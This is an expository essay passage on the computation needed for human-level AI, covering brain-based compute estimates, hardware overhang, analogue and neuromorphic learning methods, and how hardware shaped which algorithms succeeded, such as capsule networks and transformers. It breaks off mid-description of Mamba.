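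Cotra thought that 10²⁴ FLOP was too low, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the figure by about 1,000 and, after ruling out the lowest possibilities, arrived at a median of about 10²⁸. She also pointed out that many neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, a company could have trained a world-changing system for about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind had already used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Many companies could have afforded ten times as much computation, but none had produced such a system.

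Byrnes replies to her in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has found, however much money they have. He also expects a learning algorithm like the brain's to need about as much data as a brain does, whatever today's networks need. He thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of using a computer twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into the FLOPs a computer would need to reproduce it. This last reply is convincing unless Carlsmith's conversion was too optimistic.

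The other two replies depend on assumptions that Byrnes adopts for the sake of argument and says he doesn't exactly believe. He supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that people can understand, that it is fundamentally different from deep learning, and that researchers will eventually find it. Anyone who grants this has already accepted most of the conclusion. The rest of the conclusion is that the missing algorithm could be cheap to use. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that training would cost less than $10 million.

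It may soon be possible to test Cotra's adjusted figure. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, which would reduce 10²⁸ FLOP to between 1.3 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. This is three to five times the computation used to train Grok 4, and Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year.

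### Where the difference might come from

One explanation for the 500-fold difference is that the brain has a much better learning algorithm. The best evidence for this is how little data people need to learn, such as the number of words a child hears. This evidence doesn't depend on Carlsmith's count of spikes, so it would hold even if errors in that count changed the estimate of the brain's computation.

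People who think evolution did part of the learning reply that a newborn brain is already the product of a very long training run, which childhood only finishes. Cotra estimated the computation used in the whole run by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The total since the first neurons came to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure.

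But the human genome can store very little of what evolution found. It holds less than a gigabyte, or less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each synapse, so it can't specify the strength of every connection. It can contain a learning algorithm, a rough layout for the brain and some instincts. Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuned details, but he thinks a small team of programmers could work them out by trial and error. If he is right, evolution's enormous search produced something short enough for a program to copy. The genome's small size makes this plausible, but a short program can still be very hard to find.

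The estimate for the brain might also be too low. For a lifetime of learning to take as much computation as training Grok 4 did, the brain would have to perform 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, only five times the top of Carlsmith's main range. He mentions a study in which researchers trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron. Scaling that network's computation up to the whole brain could give 10²¹ FLOP/s. But like the perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, such a network may reproduce a lot of detail that doesn't matter. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a figure below his range stronger than those for one above it.

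Part of the difference may come from Grok 4 and a person learning different things, rather than from inefficiency. Byrnes guesses that a large language model stores about 100 times as much information of the kind found in text as an adult brain does. Some of the extra computation therefore goes into learning things that no single person knows, so it would be misleading to treat the whole factor of 500 as room for improvement.

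### Hardware overhang

If better algorithms do account for much of the difference, the world has a hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers could run far more capable AI than anyone yet knows how to program. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers had computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s, an older NVIDIA GPU, at the end of 2025. One H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is also Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Those five companies might therefore have enough arithmetic for six million human-level minds. If each mind needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would have enough for about 60,000, and if each needed 10²¹, they would have enough for about six.

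If existing computers are already fast enough, the discovery of a general learning algorithm could take effect quickly. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need new software, new chips and trained engineers. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, Krizhevsky's image network of 2012, to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion weights. Byrnes guesses three to six years for a successor, since it could reuse much of what was built for deep learning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for developing advanced AI sooner, partly because less spare hardware would then be available for it to use. Byrnes replies that if one gaming PC is enough, it is already too late to avoid that surplus.

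*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a blog post from the same year as Byrnes's, makes a closely related forecast. It predicts that the brain's learning algorithm will fit in a handful of scientific papers and will be running at scale on silicon within ten years of the post's publication. Within another ten years, it predicts, a start-up will be able to afford a system that outstrips the smartest person alive. Although "algorithmic overhang" suggests the opposite, the author agreed with a commenter that the post describes hardware running ahead of algorithms. When asked how sure he was, he put the probability at 10% or more, so the post is a bold prediction that provides little evidence.

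Another commenter objected that although a computer has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, each neuron has thousands of connections and each transistor has only a few. This comparison leaves out speed, which Byrnes estimates is about ten million times higher in silicon chips than in brains. A faster machine can make up for having fewer parts by doing one after another the steps that a slower machine does at the same time.

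AI companies complain that they can't get enough hardware, but the chips that are too few for today's algorithms could be more than enough for a better one that needs less computation. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an earlier surplus, or overhang, that AI companies have largely used up. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already producing close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and enormous amounts of digital text were available, so AI developers could expand very fast once they had a use for both.

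### Memory may run out before speed does

All these comparisons assume that arithmetic speed is the limit. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith warns against applying his estimates directly to real computers, which also need enough memory and must move data fast enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

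A Rubin GPU has the same problem on a smaller scale. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte, they take up 100 terabytes, and a Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory. It would take about 350 Rubins to hold them, although a quarter of one Rubin's peak speed would be enough for the arithmetic. More than 99.9% of the GPUs' combined peak speed would therefore be unnecessary.

Byrnes thinks that one byte per synapse is far too much. Judging by how much language models know and how much space they take up, he first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised this limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much would still fit on a Rubin, which could read all of it almost 200 times a second. A brain's useful information might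 not fit on the gaming chip, which has 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes stands by his original forecast.

He also conceded that a brain may need more room to learn than to store what it has learned, because while learning it may have to keep track of a great many possible explanations, most of them wrong. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a system from scratch on one small machine. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, argues that memory needs raise the number of GPUs required for training from one to about 1,000.

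Spreading the work over many chips creates another problem, because signals have to travel between them. To estimate how many would, Byrnes divided the brain into 400 small blocks, each simulated by its own chip, and calculated that most connections are short enough to stay inside a block. He estimated that the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of what a count of all the brain's signals would suggest. He isn't an expert on parallel computing, and he warns that the numbers are rough.

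Memory is a good reason to doubt that Byrnes's gaming PC would be enough, but a much weaker reason to doubt that any existing computers would be. Even Cannell's 1,000 GPUs are a tiny part of what a leading AI company has. The objection would be more serious if the algorithm moved data in a pattern that suits brains but no existing chip, and nobody can rule this out before seeing the algorithm.

### Running an algorithm is easier than finding it

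McCarthy's claim is about running the right program, but a computer fast enough to run a program may be much too slow to find it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 classifies a picture with about 10¹⁰ FLOP, but according to Carlsmith, training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. In 2007 McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and blamed it on missing ideas. DeepMind's programs used new ideas to overcome the weakness within ten years. But AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, also played about five million games against itself, which no computer of 1977 could have finished in its programmers' lifetimes.

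A system that learns as people do might need much less computation to train. Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Even so, researchers would have to try many algorithms before they found the right one. Epoch AI points out that published figures for training computation cover only the final run, not the experiments before it.

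At worst, the search for a general learning algorithm would take as much computation as evolution did, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 200 trillion times what was used to train Grok 4. Researchers should need far less, because they can reason about why an algorithm failed, study the brain, and drop a bad idea after a short trial. How much less is unknown, because a good algorithm might show its advantage only after something like a full childhood of learning.

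Suppose that finding the algorithm does require trials, and that each trial takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A typical GPU of 2013 would have needed about 32,000 years for one trial, so it isn't surprising that nobody had found the algorithm by then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using roughly half of its computing power for research and training, and half of those chips, running at a third of their peak speed, could complete about 9,000 such trials a year.

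Each trial might still take a long time. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, and Byrnes estimates that a run ten times larger on the same amount of equipment would take 140 days. The system would have to take in experience about 80 times faster than a person does. This is easy with books and videos, but a robot can't handle real objects 80 times faster, so a system that had to learn mainly by handling them could take years to train, however fast its chips were. Byrnes doubts that it would have to learn this way, since people who grew up in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual ones.

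Cotra's point about companies that could have trained such a system and didn't was therefore weak in 2020, when a full-sized trial was still a major project. It becomes stronger each year that thousands of trials are affordable and nobody finds the algorithm, provided that somebody is looking for it. A company that uses nearly all its computing power to improve the kind of network it already sells would provide little evidence either way.

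## The view that learning cannot be separated from the machine

The inventors McCarthy described simulated their unusual machines on ordinary computers and then doubted that the machines were worth building. People who would start with the hardware reply that such a simulation does a lot of unnecessary work. A digital computer makes its transistors behave as perfect switches, so it needs thousands of them to multiply two numbers. A single transistor can do roughly the same multiplication if engineers let its current vary smoothly.

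### Arithmetic with currents

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, helped start neuromorphic engineering in the 1980s by designing circuits of this kind. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) explains how such a circuit can compute a neural network's weighted sums. Each weight is an electric charge stored on a transistor, and each input is a voltage. The current through the transistor is approximately the product of the two, and when several transistors share an output wire, their currents add up. In the small network that estimates the price of a flat, the sum for unit A (0.5 × bathrooms + 0.25 × bedrooms) would take two transistors and a wire.

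Mead estimates that a chip three centimetres square could hold a network with a trillion weights in this form and run it on about a ten-thousandth of the power that a digital chip of similar size would need. He also thinks smooth physical quantities might help with training, since rounding to digital values interferes with gradient descent. But he calls his design for analogue backpropagation "quite speculative", and he lists several obstacles even to running a trained network. For example, noise builds up as an analogue signal passes through many layers, and small transistors differ from one another more than large ones do.

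Existing analogue chips are far from his estimate. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) compares IBM's research chip HERMES, which stores its weights in analogue memory, with NVIDIA's H100. HERMES does 2.5 trillion operations per second per watt in its more precise mode and 9.8 trillion in its less precise one, while the H100 does 5.7 trillion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HERMES, because IBM used an older manufacturing process and the H100 figure is a best case, but these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 10,000.

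Giacomo Indiveri denies that the brain has an algorithm distinct from its material, and concludes that engineers should design algorithms and hardware together. The uses he recommends are more modest than this theory. In Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022), he suggests processing sensor data where a fast response and low power matter most, such as in a medical wristband that works without a phone. An ordinary computer could do the same job with a large enough battery.

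### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, whose laboratory produced AlexNet, gave a more specific reason for tying learning to the machine in 2022. He called the idea mortal computation, and the argument has four steps:

1. Two analogue devices of the same design differ slightly, because no factory can make them identical.
2. Weights that work well on one device therefore work less well on another.
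3. So each device has to learn for itself, using its own circuits.
4. Nobody has an exact description of those circuits, so the device needs a learning algorithm that works without one.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton as writing that the learned weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". When the device breaks, what it has learned is lost. The weights of an ordinary neural network are immortal in the sense that any number of computers can run a copy.

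The fourth step is a problem for backpropagation. Suppose that an analogue version of the flat-price network has a faulty connection between B and the price. Its weight is set to 2, but the connection really multiplies by 1.6. For the flat with one bathroom and two bedrooms, the estimate is now 1.8 instead of 2.0, which is 1.2 below the true price. The gradient for the weight between bedrooms and B should be:

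−1.2 × 1.6 × 2 = −3.84

But anyone who trusts the setting will calculate:

−1.2 × 2 × 2 = −4.8

This is 25% too large. The weight still moves in the right direction, but in a deep network such errors accumulate from layer to layer, as *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) explains. Engineers can avoid these errors by putting the digital converters that LeCun objected to between the layers. However, the converters can use more energy than the analogue computation itself, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* by Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026).

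Hinton's argument doesn't rule out backpropagation, because an approximate model of the device may be good enough. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) introduced physics-aware training, in which the real device processes the input and a digital model of it then computes the gradients. Since the error is calculated from the real device's output, the model's gradients only have to move the weights in roughly the right direction. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, report that researchers have used this method on optical, mechanical and electronic systems, including an optical network with 10,000 adjustable parameters. Its drawback is that a digital computer has to run alongside the device throughout training.

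Nudging the weights at random requires no description of the device, but Momeni and colleagues warn that this usually gets slower in proportion to the number of weights, which would make it far too slow for a large network. A mortal computer therefore needs a faster way to find out how each weight should change.

### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's own proposal is the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass of backpropagation with a second forward pass. The network receives a real example in one pass and a false one in the other. For handwritten digits, a real example could be a picture of a 3 with the label "3", and a false one could be the same picture with the label "7".

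Each layer has its own objective. It should produce a high value of a quantity called goodness for real examples and a low value for false ones. A common choice for goodness is the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs. In the flat-price network, A and B have outputs of 1.0 and 0.5, so the goodness of their layer is 1.0² + 0.5² = 1.25. To find out how the weight between bedrooms and B affects this, the device needs only B's output and the number of bedrooms:

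2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2

The weight goes up for a real example and down for a false one. The calculation doesn't involve the faulty connection between B and the price, or anything later in the network. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and chooses the one that produces the strongest response.

Hinton (2022), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks*, says that the network doesn't have to store its neurons' activity, so it could learn from a continuous stream of data without stopping. Synced (2022) reports an error rate of 1.4% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This is a respectable result on an easy test, but the method can be fragile. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Scholz, Das and Yang tried to reproduce Hinton's work and found that small changes to the settings sharply reduced performance and that plain gradient descent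 never reached a solution.

Momeni's group has adapted the idea to physical systems that use sound, microwaves and light. In their version, a layer compares its responses to real and false examples by direction instead of size, which avoids a rescaling step that is hard to do physically. The method still requires some knowledge of how each layer behaves. The group thinks it is far from clear that any method that gives each layer its own objective can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

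### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio's equilibrium propagation (2017) makes more use of physics. It applies to systems that settle by themselves into a state of minimum energy, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Similarly, the voltages in a network of resistors settle at the values that waste the least power.

Training has two phases. In the free phase, the system receives an input and settles. In the nudged phase, it receives the same input while a weak force pulls its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the two states.

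A circuit with two adjustable resistors is enough to show this. One connects a 1-volt input to the output, and the other connects the output to ground, at 0 volts. Each has a conductance of 1, which measures how easily current flows through it, so the output settles at 0.5 volts. The target is 0.6. For simplicity, the trainer sets the output directly to 0.51 volts in the second phase, a variant called coupled learning. Each conductance then changes by 10 times the difference between the squares of its two voltage drops:

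| | Resistor to input | Resistor to ground |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage drop, free phase | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Voltage drop, nudged phase | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Free square minus nudged square | 0.0099 | −0.0101 |
| New conductance | 1.099 | 0.899 |

With the new conductances, the output settles at 0.55 volts, halfway to the target. The rule adjusted each resistor without using any information about the other. If one had been faulty, the fault would have affected the measured voltages, and the rule would have corrected for it without anyone knowing it was there.

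In the general form, the system's total energy in the nudged phase is its ordinary energy plus β times the error, where β is a small number that sets the strength of the nudge. The gradient for a weight is then approximately:

(energy slope in nudged state − energy slope in free state) ÷ β

The energy slope is how fast the energy changes as that weight increases while the rest of the system stays fixed. As β gets smaller, the result approaches the gradient that backpropagation would give for the same system. Setting the output directly, as in the two-resistor example, is easier to build but isn't generally equivalent to gradient descent.

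The best evidence that the method can scale up comes from ordinary GPUs. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of the test pictures, compared with 12.2% after training with backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of scaling up other physical systems may come more from the systems than from the learning method. But they chose a kind of network that is convenient to simulate, and they don't know whether anyone could build it efficiently as a physical device.

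### What devices have learned so far

The devices that have learned with their own circuits are tiny. *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, 2023) describes an electronic network of self-adjusting transistors that learned without a computer. It learned to reproduce a curve and to compute XOR, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. No purely linear network can compute XOR. Three years later, the largest transistor network of this kind still had only 32 adjustable connections.

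Ulmann and colleagues say that such circuits can find reliable gradients despite device faults. But according to *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025), the builders of the 32-connection circuit had to modify the learning rule to make it less sensitive to analogue imperfections.

Optical chips have handled tasks of about the same difficulty. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent light forwards and backwards through a four-port chip and measured the gradients from the interference between the two beams. The chip learned to sort points by their position in simple patterns, with accuracies of 96% and 98%. It performed backpropagation physically, so an analogue device doesn't always need a new algorithm. A spiking optical chip in *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025), with four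 input and four output neurons, learned to distinguish the letters S, J, T and U.

Momeni and colleagues report that a larger machine, made by the quantum computing company D-Wave, learned to recognize MNIST digits as accurately as software did. It used a version of equilibrium propagation, but it relied on external memory to store the results of one phase while it ran the other. Momeni and colleagues think physical learning will save energy only once it works without such external support.

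Some results that sound similar are weaker evidence. The optical chip in *Nonlinear Photonic Neuromorphic Chips for Spiking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusted itself in place, but only to match weights it had been given. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) reports 94.49% accuracy on MNIST with 1,796 adjustable parameters, but the chip exists only in simulation. Katti and colleagues write that most neuromorphic chips, apart from Loihi and SpiNNaker, still depend on training done elsewhere.

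The most ambitious transistor networks are also simulated. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) used detailed models of real transistors and a rule like the one in the two-resistor example. A network of 1,247 transistors classified small pictures of handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy, compared with about 96% for simple linear methods. With simulated noise and differences between transistors, its accuracy fell only to 96.9%. Another network, with 13,664 transistors, learned to write short sentences about quantum mechanics, some of them new, from a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols.

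A model with a trillion weights has about 30 billion times as many adjustable parts as the 32-connection circuit, and about 70 million times as many as the largest simulated one. Nobody has shown that any of these methods works at that scale.

### Less energy or new abilities

Defenders of this view sometimes claim that a different machine could learn the same things with less energy, and sometimes that it could learn in ways ordinary computers cannot. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second, though only indirectly. Ordinary computers already learn XOR, digits and photographs, so success on these tasks shows only that another machine can learn them too. The energy savings are mostly projections, such as the possible 10,000-fold saving over GPUs that Momeni and colleagues cite for training by physical processes.

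Mortality would use up some of that saving. Ulmann and colleagues note that running a network can account for more than 90% of its total energy and cost, because a company trains it once and then uses it many times. Suppose training takes 1 unit of energy, running takes 9, and the company's customers own a million devices. If mortal devices cut the energy by a factor of 10,000 but each has to learn everything for itself, training them all takes 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 units, ten times the digital total of 10. If each device starts with weights from a digital computer and needs only 1% of the full training to adjust them, the total falls to about 2 units, including the original training. *Lock-in EP* (2026) gives some reason to hope for this, because in its simulations a form of equilibrium propagation restored a trained network after device defects had disturbed its weights.

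The claim about new abilities has a weak and a strong form. Kleiner points out that a mortal computation could be an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, or one that goes beyond what digital computers can do. Mathematical results described by Ulmann and colleagues count heavily against the strong form. In a standard model, analogue computers can compute exactly the same functions as digital ones. They seem more powerful only if one assumes perfect precision, and the advantage disappears once the machine must tolerate small disturbances.

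The weaker form of this view is that a large enough energy saving would change what machines can learn in practice. If a physical machine used 10,000 times less energy, its owner could train networks that nobody could afford to train on GPUs, and some of them might have abilities that smaller networks lack. Momeni and colleagues cite a projection that optical hardware would be about 100 times more efficient at running current language models, and 10,000 times or more for much larger ones. The argument depends on achieving such a saving first, and it gives no reason to expect better learning from a small analogue device.

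*Towards Efficient and Trustworthy AI Through Hardware-Algorithm-Communication Co-Design* (Rajendran, Simeone and Al-Hashimi, 2023) suggests that noisy hardware could have a more distinctive benefit, helping AI systems judge their own uncertainty. Today's systems are often confidently wrong, and a system can judge its uncertainty better by comparing many slightly different versions of its answer. The noise already in the hardware could supply that variation. A digital computer can also produce random numbers, so using hardware noise is again a way to save effort.

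### Can ordinary computers simulate the device?

If analogue machines can't compute anything new, researchers can in principle test any analogue learning method on an ordinary computer. The usual answer is that the simulation may take too much computation. Momeni and colleagues explain that a more accurate model of a physical system needs a finer grid, and the computation can grow exponentially with the system's size. *Near-Equilibrium Propagation training in nonlinear wave systems* (2025) adds that training in simulation can work for small devices, but larger ones differ too much from their models.

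This is a good reason to train a large device directly, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can discover the learning algorithm without the device, unless the device shows no benefit until it is too large to simulate. To find out whether a method works, a researcher can simulate typical defects instead of reproducing every defect of one particular chip. Pandey and colleagues did this because testing many designs in hardware is slow and laborious. Researchers also studied equilibrium propagation in simulated networks in 2017, and the earliest physical demonstrations that Kerjan and colleagues list are from 2022.

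Even so, the people who developed equilibrium propagation were looking for a rule that a physical system could follow. On a GPU, the method usually has to simulate the settling that a circuit does by itself, and in the ImageNet test it did slightly worse than backpropagation. A researcher who had only GPUs and cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to pursue it.

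## The view that available hardware decides which algorithms succeed

If researchers with GPUs have little reason to pursue equilibrium propagation, they may be overlooking other ideas for the same reason. Hooker argues that this kind of pressure has shaped the whole history of AI, because an idea can succeed just by suiting the available hardware and software, which she calls winning the hardware lottery.

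### How a good idea can look like a failure

Researchers judge a method by its results, which depend on how large a network they can train and how many experiments they have time to run. Both depend on how well the method runs on their hardware. A good method that runs badly will therefore get poor results, and nobody can tell from the results alone that the hardware was the cause.

Hooker adds that success depends on many things, and any one of them going wrong can cause failure. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but had trouble producing precise enough parts, and others had to rediscover his main ideas a century later. Her clearest example of the damage is the long delay before GPUs revived neural networks.

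Software can favour an idea in the same way. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, two programming languages that handle logical expressions well. This suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as rules. People who worked on neural networks had no clearly suitable language until MATLAB in 1992, and most of them used low-level languages such as C++. Hooker thinks that the long popularity of symbolic AI can't be separated from these tools. But McCarthy designed LISP for AI research, so the idea also shaped the tools.

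If Hooker is right, a laboratory that sets out to find the algorithm first has already chosen its hardware, because it searches on the GPUs it can buy and will tend to find algorithms that do well on them. Chip designers then study those algorithms to decide what the next chip needs, so the next chip favours the same kind of algorithm. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, in which AI researchers design algorithms around older hardware while engineers optimise future chips for current algorithms.

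Hardware can strongly favor some algorithms over others. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, NVIDIA's A100 GPU does over 300 trillion operations per second when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers, but at most 20 trillion in more general 32-bit arithmetic. Some of that difference comes from the lower precision, but an algorithm that doesn't consist mainly of matrix multiplication may still run at a fifteenth of the speed. The design philosophy of Google's first TPU, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), was "to keep the matrix unit busy".

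### Capsule networks

Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, whose best-known form Hinton and two colleagues presented in 2017. They wanted to correct a weakness of convolutional networks, which are good at detecting the parts of an object but poor at checking how the parts fit together. A convolutional network may classify a picture as a face even if the mouth is above the eyes. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call this the Picasso problem in *Learning with Capsules*.

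An ordinary unit outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of units that together output a list of numbers, or vector. The vector's length shows how confident the network is that something is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and angle. Capsules for parts pass their information to capsules for whole objects by a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. Each part capsule predicts the vector of each possible whole, by multiplying its own vector by a grid of weights that belongs to that pair of capsules.
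2. Each whole capsule adds up the predictions it receives. Every part has a fixed total influence to divide among the wholes, and at first it divides this equally.
3. The network "squashes" the sum so that its length is below 1. A length of L becomes L² ÷ (1 + L²).
4. Each part shifts its influence towards the wholes whose vectors agree with its predictions, and the network repeats steps 2 to 4, typically three times in all.

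Suppose an eye, a nose and a mouth each predict a vector of length 2 for a face, and each gives the face half its influence. If all three predictions point the same way, the sum has a length of 3, which becomes 0.9. If the mouth is upside down and its prediction points the opposite way, the sum has a length of 1, which becomes 0.5, so the mismatch already shows in the first round.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe trying to run such networks. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report that their convolutional version of the design needed about a quarter as many operations and a sixteenth as many weights as their ordinary convolutional network. It still ran much more slowly in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main software frameworks for neural networks, and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. The new operations ran reasonably well on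 CPUs, but not on the GPUs and TPUs that almost all AI researchers use.

### Why accelerators ran them badly

Part of the explanation is software. A framework sends work to an accelerator through kernels, short programs that each carry out one kind of operation. Engineers have spent years tuning the kernels for common operations, and capsule networks need different ones. One option, described in Adrian Colyer's 2019 blog post on Barham and Isard's paper, is to have a tool generate the new kernel. When Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary convolution, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. In another test, the tool took about 17 minutes to beat a hand-tuned kernel, but a whole network may need many kernels.

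The easiest and fastest solution was to assemble the capsule operations from existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed. Barham and Isard say that researchers fall off a "performance cliff" when they try a computation that nobody has previously identified as important. Vasilache, Zinenko and colleagues, who developed one of the automatic tools, had made a similar complaint in *Tensor Comprehensions* (2018) about the penalty for newly invented operations.

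The rest of the explanation is that a capsule network's small grids of weights fit poorly on the chip. The standard capsule network for handwritten digits has 1,152 part capsules and 10 whole capsules, one for each digit, and each pairing of a part with a whole has its own 8-by-16 grid of weights. Laid side by side, the ten grids for one part capsule would measure 8 by 160 and fill only 2% of a TPU's 256-by-256 grid of multipliers.

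The predictions also take up a lot of room. Each has 16 numbers, so for a batch of 100 pictures there are:

1,152 × 10 × 16 × 100 = 18.4 million numbers

At four bytes each, this is 74 megabytes. The GPU tested in *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has 5.31 megabytes of on-chip storage, about a fourteenth of that, so it has to fetch the predictions from main memory again in every round of routing. Zhang and colleagues found that routing took 75% of the running time on average. During routing, the arithmetic units were busy only 39% of the time, while the units that move data were busy 86%. Waiting for memory caused 45% of the delays, and synchronisation, when one part of the chip has to wait for the others to finish, caused another 34%.

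*CapsAcc* (2018), a proposal for a capsule network chip, instead identifies squashing as the slowest step and concludes that arithmetic limits the GPU more than memory does. An engineer who wanted to speed up capsule networks would need to know which diagnosis is right before choosing between faster memory and more arithmetic units.

### Why transformers suit accelerators

The transformer is the clearest case of a design that fits its machines. Before it appeared in 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it, called the state:

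new state = f(A × previous state + B × current word)

Here A and B are grids of weights, and f is a nonlinear function. To find the state after the hundredth word, the chip must first compute the state after the ninety-ninth. It can work on many texts at once, but it has to process the words of each text in order.

A transformer uses self-attention instead. For each word, it computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares each word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. The comparisons don't depend on each other, so the chip can do them all in one large matrix multiplication. During training, the whole text is already available, so the network can predict every next word at the same time, as long as it ignores the scores for later words so that it can't look ahead.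 A trained transformer still has to write new text one word at a time.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, compared how the work in one layer grows with the number of words, n, and the length of each word's vector, d. The table applies their formulas to vectors of 512 numbers, leaving out constant factors:

| | Self-attention | Recurrent layer |
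|---|---|---|
| Operations | n² × d | n × d² |
| Operations for 64 words | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Operations for 4,096 words | 8.6 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Steps that must follow one another | a fixed number | n |

For the longer text, self-attention does eight times as much arithmetic as the recurrent layer, but the chip doesn't have to go through 4,096 steps in order. The extra arithmetic is well worth doing on a machine with thousands of arithmetic units. A machine that did one operation at a time would take eight times as long to run self-attention as the recurrent layer. If such machines had been the only ones available, researchers might well have considered self-attention wasteful for long documents.

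The transformer succeeded partly because it suited the hardware, but also because of an advantage it would have on any machine. Self-attention connects any two words directly, while in a recurrent network, information from the first word of a long text has to pass through thousands of updates to reach the last.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that self-attention and capsule routing have a lot in common. Both compare vectors by multiplying them and turn the results into shares. But a transformer layer applies the same grids of weights to every word, which produces a few large multiplications, and it computes the shares only once. A capsule layer has separate weights for each pair of capsules and revises the shares in several rounds. The two designs had different purposes, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it shows how much the details of an idea can affect its speed.

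### Changing an algorithm to fit a chip

Researchers can adapt the algorithm to the chip, the chip to the algorithm, or both, instead of leaving the match to luck. This is called co-design. In three well-known examples, they mostly adapted the algorithm.

FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues published in 2022, changes the order of the calculations in self-attention without changing the answer. For a text of 4,096 words, each set of comparisons produces a table of 16.8 million scores. A standard program writes this table to the GPU's main memory, then reads it back to convert the scores into shares. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. It keeps a running total so that it can correct earlier shares as new scores arrive, without storing the whole table. In the backward pass of backpropagation, it recomputes the scores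 instead of fetching them. In a test on an A100 GPU, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard program but moved about a ninth as much data, and it took 7 milliseconds instead of 42.

Mamba, a design by Gu and Dao (2023), returns to a kind of recurrent network but uses a simpler update, without the function f:

new state = a × previous state + b

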